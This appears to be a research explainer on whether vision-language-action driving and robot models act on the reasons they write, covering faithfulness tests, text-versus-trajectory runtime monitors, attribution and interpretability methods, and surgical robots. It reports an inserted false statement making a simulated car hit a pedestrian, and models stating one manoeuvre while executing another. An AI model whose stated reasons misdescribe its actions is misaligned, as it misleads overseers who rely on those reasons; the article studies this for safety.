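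The influence can be dangerous. The team placed a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulation and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. Without the false statement, it always stopped. The statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Four trials of each kind are few, but the pattern is plausible because a car filling the lane is much harder to overlook than a person at its edge.

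This result creates a conflict between faithful explanations and safe driving. A sentence that steers the car is a better guide to why the car moved, but an error in the sentence then becomes an error in the driving. Errors in ORION's text don't carry over into its driving, but they are common. When a pedestrian stood in its lane at least 10 metres away, ORION described things that weren't there 60% to 72% of the time. A separate safeguard that brakes for obstacles regardless of the sentence would ease the conflict, but some of the car's actions would then be unrelated to its stated reason.

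### Why the two tests seem to disagree

For ORION, the two teams agree that the meaning of the text hardly matters. For Alpamayo 1.5, *VLADriveBench* reports a strong causal effect and Manalu and colleagues report a weak one, but the measured movements are closer than "strong" and "weak" suggest. If the car kept braking at 0.17 metres per second squared for the full 6.4 seconds, its trajectory would end 3.5 metres short and differ by 1.2 metres on average. Manalu and colleagues measured 2.1 metres at the end and 0.64 metres on average. The effect in *VLADriveBench* is therefore about double theirs, although the comparison is rough because their edits covered many manoeuvres.

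Some of the difference probably comes from how closely the test images resemble Alpamayo's training data. The model learned from video of real roads. CARLA's computer graphics differ from that video, and the text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak, so the Uber researchers treat their figures as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings similar to the training data.

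The scenes also differed in how strongly they contradicted the text. On an empty street, the only evidence against a sentence about a pedestrian is that no pedestrian is visible. In the rewritten nudge, the truck was still in plain view on the same side as before.

The teams measured strength in different ways. Uber's team compared the shift with the ordinary variation between plans, so a small shift that occurs almost every time counts as strong. Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of losing all the cameras. Both descriptions are fair, but an engineer who wants to know whether a sentence made a car brake needs the size of the shift in metres.

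The record of the car's recent motion may outweigh both the text and the images. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time from Alpamayo 1.5. Removing the motion record changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning changed it least. Blanking the cameras is therefore a weaker benchmark than it sounds, at least for speed.

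The same team put a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead in CARLA and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The test doesn't isolate the text's effect on the plan, because the images changed as well. Most plans at that range also had the car braking almost to a standstill already, so stopping fully would have shortened the planned distance only a little.

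Their evidence on complete drives is harder to dismiss. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the car had to brake because the vehicle ahead had stopped. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the vehicle in 13 of them. When the researchers added a penalty for trajectories that ran into the obstacle, without retraining the model, the car hit none. So the action decoder could plan a stop, and the model's text often identified the obstacle, but the text didn't get the car to brake in time. One of the four researchers works at NVIDIA, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its own model.

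Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in *CausalDriveBench*, and the model's trajectory stayed exactly the same. They did this in only one scene, which shows that the text can fail to influence the trajectory but not how often that happens.

*CausalDriveBench* mainly tests whether models understand what causes a car's behaviour. Suppose a car drives through a green light past a waiting pedestrian and a parked van. The car proceeds because of the light, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. On 7,285 such questions, the best of 13 models was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. A score below chance may be partly due to the format of the answers, because the benchmark counts an answer as wrong if the software can't read it. Models that answered more questions correctly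 did not tend to produce more accurate trajectories. Thirteen models are too few to be conclusive, and answering questions about a scene is a different task from giving a reason for one's own action, but a developer shouldn't take good answers as evidence of good driving.

### Whether the car does what the text announces

In a simpler check that needs no editing, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text stated a planned move to the left or right and looked at which side its trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155, a little worse than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

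These figures probably make Alpamayo look worse than it is. The test measured left and right from the direction the car was facing at the start, which can mislead when the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left to avoid a rubbish bin. Its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved that way, so the endpoint test would count this as a contradiction. Relative to the lane, however, the car did move left as planned, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

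AutoVLA's score may be inflated for a similar reason. Its typical left and right trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of the announcements were about turns, which are obvious from the endpoint. AutoVLA also receives a navigation instruction, so the text and the movement could agree just because both follow it.

Yu and colleagues compared the model's sentences with its trajectories by hand, looking at the lanes and the video. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated reconstructions of real drives. They first judged the sentences alone, passing those that described the scene correctly, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty failed, 43 of them because they got the scene wrong, for example by citing a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane.

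Sentences about routine driving were the most reliable. Of those about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and three of eight about giving way. People are most likely to want explanations for these less routine manoeuvres.

In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable sentence, the trajectory did not carry out the manoeuvre in the text. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. Another eight unsafe trajectories came with unreliable sentences. In the whole collection, 15 of the 17 unsafe trajectories therefore came with text that was visibly unreliable or mismatched with the movement.

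This is the best evidence so far that stated reasoning has some practical value, and it holds whether or not the text caused anything. The rates won't apply to ordinary traffic, because the team picked scenes for variety. One person labelled most of the pairs. When two people independently judged the sentences in a harder set of hazardous scenes, they agreed on 13 of 19.

### A monitor that compares words with movement

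Yu and colleagues then tried to automate the comparison, so that a runtime monitor could raise an alarm when the trajectory does not match the text. This is difficult because the text describes lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions.

The simplest monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the sentence into standard actions, labels the trajectory using fixed limits on speed and curvature, and checks whether the two agree. A more flexible version uses a language model to score how well the sentence matches the positions, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers the alarm. The best version also gives the language model the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which handles the case of the rubbish bin on the bend.

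| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False flags, of 74 matches | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase dictionary | 9 | 13 | 0.002 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions only | 18 | 15 | Not timed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lanes | 21 | 4 | Not timed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lanes | 21 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
| Jev 1.14, with lanes | 23 | 22 | 0.10 seconds |

Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. For example, one language model rejected "stop" because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Other errors came from missing information. The monitor has no data on other vehicles, so it can't check a sentence such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and may take slight acceleration as a sign that the gap is closing.

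Speed is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek's model is so slow that it could check only about one plan in 38, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 37.5 metres before each check finished. Jev, which picks an answer without writing any text, is nearly fast enough to keep up with the car, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs.

False alarms would also be a nuisance. The version with Claude Opus 5.5 and lanes flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories in the reliable group, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. At ten plans a second, that rate would mean about two false alarms every second on the road. In a test with a smaller language model, waiting for two flags in a row raised the share of correct flags from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

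The monitor also worked with text from which people had already removed the unreliable sentences, and a car wouldn't have that help. It can't flag a dangerous plan when the text matches the trajectory, which was the case for five of the 15 unsafe plans the team collected from hazardous scenes. A driverless car would still need safeguards that check for obstacles directly.

### When fog changes the story

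A change in the reason a model states can be a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, added noise, darkness, glare or fog to the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives and compared Alpamayo-R1's stated reasons and planned trajectories before and after. The trajectory deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These distances combine the gaps at all 64 positions in the plan, so the typical gap at any one position was about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

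When the researchers used a changed sentence as an alarm for deviations above 5 metres on this combined measure, 83% of the alarms were correct, and they caught 65% of the cases. The alarm worked best in mild conditions. The researchers had the undisturbed image for comparison, which a car in real fog would not have. They suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

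They also say clearly that the link between the text and the trajectory is a correlation. Bad images could make both worse without either affecting the other. Darkness changed 39% of the sentences but increased the average error of the trajectory by only 5 centimetres. If the sentences strongly controlled the driving, the error would probably have increased more.

In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became a statement that nothing needed attention, although the vehicle was still there. The model's wording was as confident in fog as in clear weather, so a person who read only the explanation given in fog would have had no reason to doubt it.

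Writing a reason seems to help Alpamayo-R1 drive. Its trajectories were 11.8% closer to the human driver's when it wrote a sentence than when the researchers cut the text off after one token. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that always wrote a sentence in training may drive badly when it can't. But writing a sentence can improve the driving even if the reason it gives didn't cause any particular movement.

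### Training models to mean what they write

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance functional, to distinguish it from faithful reasoning. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good driving doesn't reliably produce good explanations.

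They also trained a driving model with a reward for both driving accurately and passing checks by a critic, a smaller model named Pinocchio. Pinocchio checks whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the trajectory fits both the decision and the justification.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, all five links held in 61.4% of cases. The figure was 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories, and 57.5% for one whose reward also compared its reasoning with an expert's. The model's average trajectory error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Google's Gemini graded these results and had also labelled the examples from which the critic learned, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini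 grades highly. But people who labelled a sample of 100 mostly agreed with Gemini.

The team also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both text and trajectory 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to establish an improvement. Faced with a fallen cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but then steered without slowing down, and the model with the trajectory reward wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

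A model may pass every check and still not use its text, and someone would have to edit the text to find out. Results from the two Alpamayo versions suggest that training may help. In Uber's test, the inserted braking sentences had more than five times as much effect on version 1.5, which NVIDIA had rewarded for matching its actions to its reasoning, as on Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues found a similar increase for two of the three ways they changed the text's meaning. But according to *VLADriveBench*, version 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, so the reward may not explain the whole increase.

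### What stated reasoning is good for now

Stated reasoning is most useful to engineers who are looking for problems in recorded drives. Delay doesn't matter there, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. When Yu and colleagues set their monitors to flag anything short of a perfect match, the versions with a language model caught at least 88% of the mismatches. But more than half of the flags were wrong, and an engineer would have had to review at least half of the 100 plans. At the normal setting, the version with Claude Opus 5.5 and lanes flagged only 25 plans and still caught 21 of the 26 mismatches.

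The text is also a reasonable clue to what the model has detected. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object that a model's text had cited, such as a truck, and ran the model again. They found no case in which the new text still mentioned the missing object. The planned path changed less reliably. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text switched from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. An engineer could therefore treat a sentence about a truck as a sign that the model detected the truck, and check the video, but not as proof that the truck caused the car's movement.

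A court should be cautious about the reasons a car states for its actions. If a car's log contains "slowing for the pedestrian", the sentence alone doesn't establish that the pedestrian had any effect on the brakes. Investigators who can replay the crash can test this by reversing the sentence, deleting it or removing the pedestrian from the images. If the car brakes just as hard after each change to the text, but less hard once the pedestrian is removed, then its braking depended on the images and not on the sentence.

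The text gives a supervisor in a moving car a poor basis for deciding whether to step in. It comes late, it is worded as confidently when it is wrong as when it is right, and a third of the sentences in Yu and colleagues' collection were unreliable. Developers would also have to repeat the tests for every new model, and none of these experiments covered Alpamayo 2 Super.

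## Heat maps, internal features and readable designs

Driving models' written explanations are weak evidence of why a car moved, so researchers also look for the reasons behind a decision in other ways. They score the parts of an input image, study the numbers inside the network, or design the policy so that people can read it. A fair test of any of these methods is whether an engineer could use it to find a fault, such as a car braking for the painted stripes of a crossing and not for the people on them.

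### How to compute a heat map

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. The simplest method is masking, which covers one part of the image at a time and runs the network again. Suppose a network's braking strength is 0.90 for a street scene. It falls to 0.25 with a grey patch over the pedestrian and to 0.80 with a patch over the stripes, and it stays at 0.90 with a patch over the sky. The scores are the drops in braking strength, 0.65, 0.10 and 0, so the heat map shows the pedestrian brightly and the stripes faintly. The scores depend partly on the patch itself, which is an unusual thing to see in a street scene.

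Gradient methods are faster. They run backpropagation to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their weakness is that a slight change may do nothing even when the whole object matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Let $f$ be the braking strength and $x$ the share of the pedestrian that is visible. The braking is 0.993 when she is fully visible and 0 when she is hidden, so she accounts for all of it. But the gradient with her fully visible is only

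$$f'(1) = 5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$$

and the map leaves her almost dark. A method called Integrated Gradients corrects this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one:

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$$

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which most features changed sign when an average baseline was used instead of a blank one.

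*TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the planned trajectories of two versions of a seven-camera driving model. One version's map highlighted a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left who was less apparent in the other's. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional visual cue. That caution is right, because an engineer could not tell from the two maps whether either model would have hit anyone.

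### Whether the maps depend on the model

A map can look sensible even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change. Plain gradients did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values, gave practically the same map even when the weights were random. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar images.

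The signed scores from Integrated Gradients lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the team randomised the network's top layers, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so shapes from the photograph appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging the map by eye would probably accept it.

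Later work has complicated these checks, which date from 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can confound the comparison between a trained and a random network, and reports that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on redesigned tasks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking, but later research found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such tests too. Sarpong and Commey treat the 2018 checks as necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so an investigator who tried several methods could pick the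 map that suited the case.

### What a highlighted pedestrian leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows where the evidence was, but not what the network inferred from it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". In the Tempe crash, a heat map could have highlighted the woman throughout without revealing that Uber's software kept changing its label for her.

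*Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) tests whether concepts that people can name, such as "dark" or "orange", influence a robot's decision. An engineer collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, and records the numbers that each set produces in one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which the two sets differ. The concept's score is the share of test scenes in which shifting the layer's numbers slightly in that direction makes the robot more likely to make a given decision, such as turning away. The method also tries many directions and reports how much the score varies.

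The team trained a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, to avoid an orange box, using 175 pictures of obstacles and 175 of free space. The network classified every validation picture correctly. Many of the 20 engineering students shown the training pictures guessed that it had learned to recognise orange. The concept test indicated that it had learned to tell dark things from light ones, and the team supported this by varying the box's brightness. An ordinary heat map highlighted the box, which is consistent with either explanation. The finding is useful to engineers because a robot that avoids dark things may drive into a pale obstacle. Retraining only the last layer made the network rely more on orange. However, the concept test can only find concepts that someone has thought to test.

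### Removing whole objects

Driving researchers have largely replaced grey patches with realistic editing, which removes an object from the image and fills in the street behind it. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this for each detected object in 210 recorded scenes and ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 on each version. Removing a bus moved the average planned path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35.

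The averages are reasonable, but the results for single scenes were unstable. When the team repeated the test with different random numbers, only about 40% of a scene's three most influential objects stayed in the top three. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked first. Some of the movement credited to an object is therefore probably due to chance. The model also received a single still image and blank pictures from its other cameras, which is far from its normal input. An engineer could use this test to compare kinds of object, but an investigator shouldn't rely on a single ranking to explain a crash.

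Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased a pedestrian from 246 recorded scenes and compared the plans of six driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of them. When the pedestrian was present, the models made a genuine avoiding movement in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). In a separate set of scenes, a night-style filter on the image moved the plans two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did, although the pedestrian was usually still detectable. One model, DiffusionDrive, rarely hit anyone, mainly because its plans covered half the distance a human driver would have.

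These results seem to contradict Uber's simulator tests, in which an unaltered Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for the pedestrian. The set-ups may explain the difference. Yang, Huang and colleagues judged single plans, whereas small reductions in speed could add up over a simulated drive. Most of their 787 cases also came from telling the models that a car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second when the real one had mostly been standing still. The 1.9% therefore probably understates how often these models would yield on a road. The low rate is still a good reason to test them further, and their benchmark scores did not reveal it.

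Heat maps may also help without anyone interpreting them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, searched for the image regions that preserved a planned trajectory when kept and changed it when removed. They then measured how concentrated these regions were, on the theory that a plan based on very little evidence is fragile. Given one plan that ran into something and one that didn't, the measures ranked the colliding plan as riskier 77% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and simple facts about the objects in the scene gave 55% to 64%. But each map took 3 to 21 minutes to compute. A developer could run the method overnight to decide which recordings to review, but an engineer would still have to work out what was wrong in them.

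### Reading and replacing internal numbers

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from them. Suppose two activations are (0.9, 0.2) when someone tells a robot arm to fetch the soup and (0.2, 0.8) when they ask for the milk. A probe could subtract the second number from the first and output "soup" if the result is positive. An engineer then checks the probe on new trials.

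*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applied probes to five vision-language-action models that control robot arms, as part of a study with more than 420,000 trials, nearly all simulated. The probes identified the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, but the models often did not follow the instruction. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, did the task in 29 of 30 trials when instructed not to. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of trials with no instruction at all, in scenes where the objects made the task obvious.

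When the scene allowed several tasks, though, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. So the models use instructions to choose between tasks, but the word "not" seems to have no effect on at least one of them. A probe that found "pedestrian" in the activations of a car's driving model would show that the information was available, but the braking might not depend on it.

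Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, first run a model with the correct instruction and save its activations. They run it again with a corrupted instruction, such as "right plate" instead of "left plate". Then they repeat the corrupted run with the saved activations restored in one layer, $\ell$, and measure the change in the error $M$ of the planned movement:

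$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(\text{layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{corrupted})$$

Suppose the error is 0.10 with the correct instruction, 0.50 with the corrupted one and 0.20 after the repair. The effect is −0.30, so restoring that layer removed three-quarters of the 0.40 increase in error. The layer must carry information about left and right that affects the movement.

On recordings from a simulated benchmark, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to instructions that named an object that wasn't there. This suggests that a robot sent for a missing object may well pick up something else. Patching every layer takes many runs, so the study also tested a shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients. The estimates closely matched the exact results for GR00T but not for π0.5, so engineers would have to check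 the shortcut on each new model.

Grant and colleagues also inserted the activations from one complete task into another. In simulation, π0.5 reproduced the first task's movements 99.6% of the time. In a repeat with a real UR10e arm, the arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials when activations were transferred in one direction between tasks, and in 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size to the activations had this effect in one of 48 trials. When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

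The team concludes that the model replays movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why such robots fail when someone shifts an object slightly. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The team replaced activations at the very end of the part that generates movement, and did so at every step, so the recorded movement was almost certain to be reproduced. Without the inserted activations, the same arm reached for the object in its new place. A benchmark they cite provides better evidence, because it moved the objects slightly without altering the network, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

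### Finding features and changing them

Probes and patching test ideas that the engineer already has. A sparse autoencoder can suggest new ones. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few patterns $d_j$ from a very long list:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

Most of the strengths $f_j$ are zero at any moment; Grant and colleagues allowed 64 to be nonzero. If one pattern is strong whenever the gripper is about to close and absent otherwise, the engineer labels it "closing the gripper". The engineer then sets its strength to zero during a trial to see whether the gripper still closes.

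Switching off a single feature changed nothing in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, apparently because the network stores the same concept in several places. In most layers of the movement-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, however, at least 40% of such changes ruined the robot's performance. Both results make faults hard to find, because a concept may still matter when switching off its feature changes nothing, and a feature that ruins performance when switched off may have meant something other than its label.

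An autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations closely without preserving the model's behaviour. One version of the autoencoder averaged the activations over the 50 steps of a planned movement. It captured more than 95% of the variation, but when the team fed its output back into π0.5, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Other teams have steered real robot arms by changing features. According to Grant and colleagues' review, Häon and colleagues (2025) altered speed and lifting height by fixing the values of selected units, and Swann and colleagues (2026) changed which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction. Changing a feature can therefore change behaviour, at least for simple properties like speed, and this is much stronger evidence that the feature matters than a heat map provides.

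Driving models have been harder to interpret. Panda and colleagues looked for traces of each removed object between Alpamayo's language part and its action decoder. About 17% of the removals left a smaller trace than usual there but changed the plan's accuracy more than usual. The figure would be 25% if the trace were unrelated to the outcome, so the trace is informative but misses many removals that affect accuracy. They also tried translating the activations into words, a technique from research on language models. The word "bus" sometimes became more likely after they removed the bus.

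### Designs that people can read

Rudin thinks that much of this effort is misdirected. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore recommends using models that people can read from the start. She also disputes that such models are less accurate, at least when the data come in meaningful columns. A rule of a few lines about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

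Her argument works for robots whose inputs have a clear meaning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions, such as "Is the gap under 21 metres?" In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to copy neural networks. The trees did as well as the networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at a version of the video game Pong that supplied positions and speeds instead of pixels.

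However, trees soon become large. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) built a tree to imitate a network that docks a simulated ship. The network has only eight inputs, but the tree ended in 312 separate formulas. A person can check the formula behind one decision but would struggle to understand the whole policy.

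The team avoided Rudin's objection by using the tree only to search for a similar situation in which the ship would act differently. The network itself then calculates what it would do there, so a statement such as "at half this speed, the thruster would have pushed less" is true of the network even if the tree is a poor copy. Finding such a situation took 0.036 seconds on average for the ship and 0.21 seconds for a simulated pendulum. Some of the situations were physically impossible. The end of a pendulum of length $L$ must satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = L^2$, so it can't usually move sideways without also moving up or down, and the engineers had to build in that rule.

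Simple models can't handle raw camera images, which is the obvious objection to Rudin. One of Alpamayo's pictures has 125,440 pixels. A decision tree could test whether pixel 50,000 is brighter than some threshold, but this wouldn't determine whether the picture contains a pedestrian, because pedestrians can appear anywhere in it and in any colour. The objection holds for perception, but it doesn't show that everything after perception has to be opaque too.

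A concept bottleneck is one compromise. The network first estimates a list of named concepts, then bases its decision only on those estimates. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that this did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays, but raised the error rate in identifying bird species from about 18% to between 20% and 24%. In a car, the list might include "person ahead" and "red light". After the late stop for the woman with the board, the list might have shown "person ahead: 5%". An engineer could change that value to 95%, check that the car then brakes, and conclude that the fault lay in recognising her. The part of the network that produced the 5% would remain opaque, and a car would need a much longer list of concepts than a bird classifier does.

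The object list in a modular car works in much the same way. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) tested how using such a list affects driving in *PlanT*. Their planner received a list of vehicles and the route instead of images, and in the CARLA simulator it matched the expert software it had learned from. With an ordinary detector supplying the list, it beat the best earlier system by more than 10 points out of 100. So a readable list needn't make driving worse, at least in a simulator, which has fewer subtle cues than a real street. Tesla and Waymo have made different choices about this, but neither has published a comparison that would establish the effect on real roads.

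### What has run on a working robot

| Method | Where researchers have shown it | What an engineer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Recorded drives | Reliance on the wrong part of the image |
| Removing objects | Recorded drives | People or things that the plan ignores |
| Concept tests | A real JetBot; a simulated arm and car | Reliance on the wrong property, such as darkness |
| Probes | Simulated arms | Whether information is present |
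| Activation patching and insertion | A real UR10e arm; simulated arms | Where information affects the movement |
| Steering and sparse autoencoders | Real and simulated arms | Features that change speed, grip or choice of object |
| Decision trees | A simulated ship, a pendulum and games | A wrong threshold or formula |
| Concept bottlenecks | Bird photographs and X-rays | A wrong estimate of a named concept |
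| Object lists | Real cars, including Uber's and Waymo's | A missing or mislabelled object |

The evidence for internal features on real robots comes from arms handling objects on tables, and the UR10e experiment covered only one model and one pair of tasks. In most of these studies, the researchers made the change themselves and measured its effect, which is easier than tracing an unknown fault. The JetBot is an exception because its makers expected it to have learned something else. Object lists have the strongest record because investigators used one after a death in Tempe, and it led them to a rule that Uber could rewrite.

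## What surgical robots can tell a surgeon

A surgeon has time to use a robot's explanation during pauses in an operation, but few hospital robots make decisions that need explaining. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy. Learned policies that can clip or cut by themselves are still in laboratories.

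### Who moves the instruments

In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live pigs in two operations. Surgeons controlled every movement from a console, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, although the title of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could suggest that the robots worked alone. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. If an instrument had cut the wrong duct, investigators would have questioned the surgeon and checked the calibration, because there was no learned policy to explain.

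Autonomous surgical robots choose at least some of their own movements, and the least risky do an assistant's work. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, trained a policy to move the surgical camera in response to six kinds of request, because the picture alone doesn't always show what the surgeon wants to see next. On a model of the body, it always succeeded at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, but levelled the horizon only half the time. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), the surgeon points with an instrument and the robot grasps the bowel and holds it back. This worked in 80% of attempts on pig tissue removed from the body. The surgeon can judge both tasks by watching the screen, and a failed attempt usually wastes only a little time, whereas cutting a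 duct is much harder to undo.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, describe a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners that does the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. It has two learned models, a planner that writes short instructions and a movement model that carries them out with a da Vinci robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, gives the timing:

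1. Every three seconds, the planner processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
2. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed.
3. The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the movement model.
4. The movement model combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

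The robot pauses when a person has to load a clip or change a tool.

Both models learned by imitation. People operated the robot on more than 30 gallbladders removed from pigs, and sometimes deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers to demonstrate a recovery. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 demonstrations in total.

SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on each of eight new gallbladders without anyone taking over. Recovering from mistakes was important to this result, because a robot that got each step right 97% of the time and could not retry would finish all 17 in $0.97^{17} \approx 60\%$ of operations. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots a tube or fails to grasp the gallbladder and then tries again.

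The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though it moved more smoothly. A removed organ doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The team used red dye to imitate blood, which tested whether the robot could handle the changed appearance but not whether it could stop bleeding.

### What the instructions reveal and what they hide

A surgeon watching SRT-H could read which step it was on and whether it was correcting itself. According to The Robot Report, the surgeon could also overrule it aloud with a phrase such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". SRT-H's movement model receives the instruction as an input, and the recoveries suggest that changing the instruction changes the movement. This is an advantage over the driving models that write a reason but may then plan the trajectory from the images regardless of it.

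The instructions SRT-H displays may not always affect what it does. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, some robot arms did the usual task even when told not to. SRT-H's 17 steps follow a regular order, so its movement model could often predict the next step from the images without using the instruction. A counterfactual test would be to instruct it to clip the right tube when the left one is due. If the arm still went to the left tube, the words on the screen would be a poor guide to what the robot was about to do.

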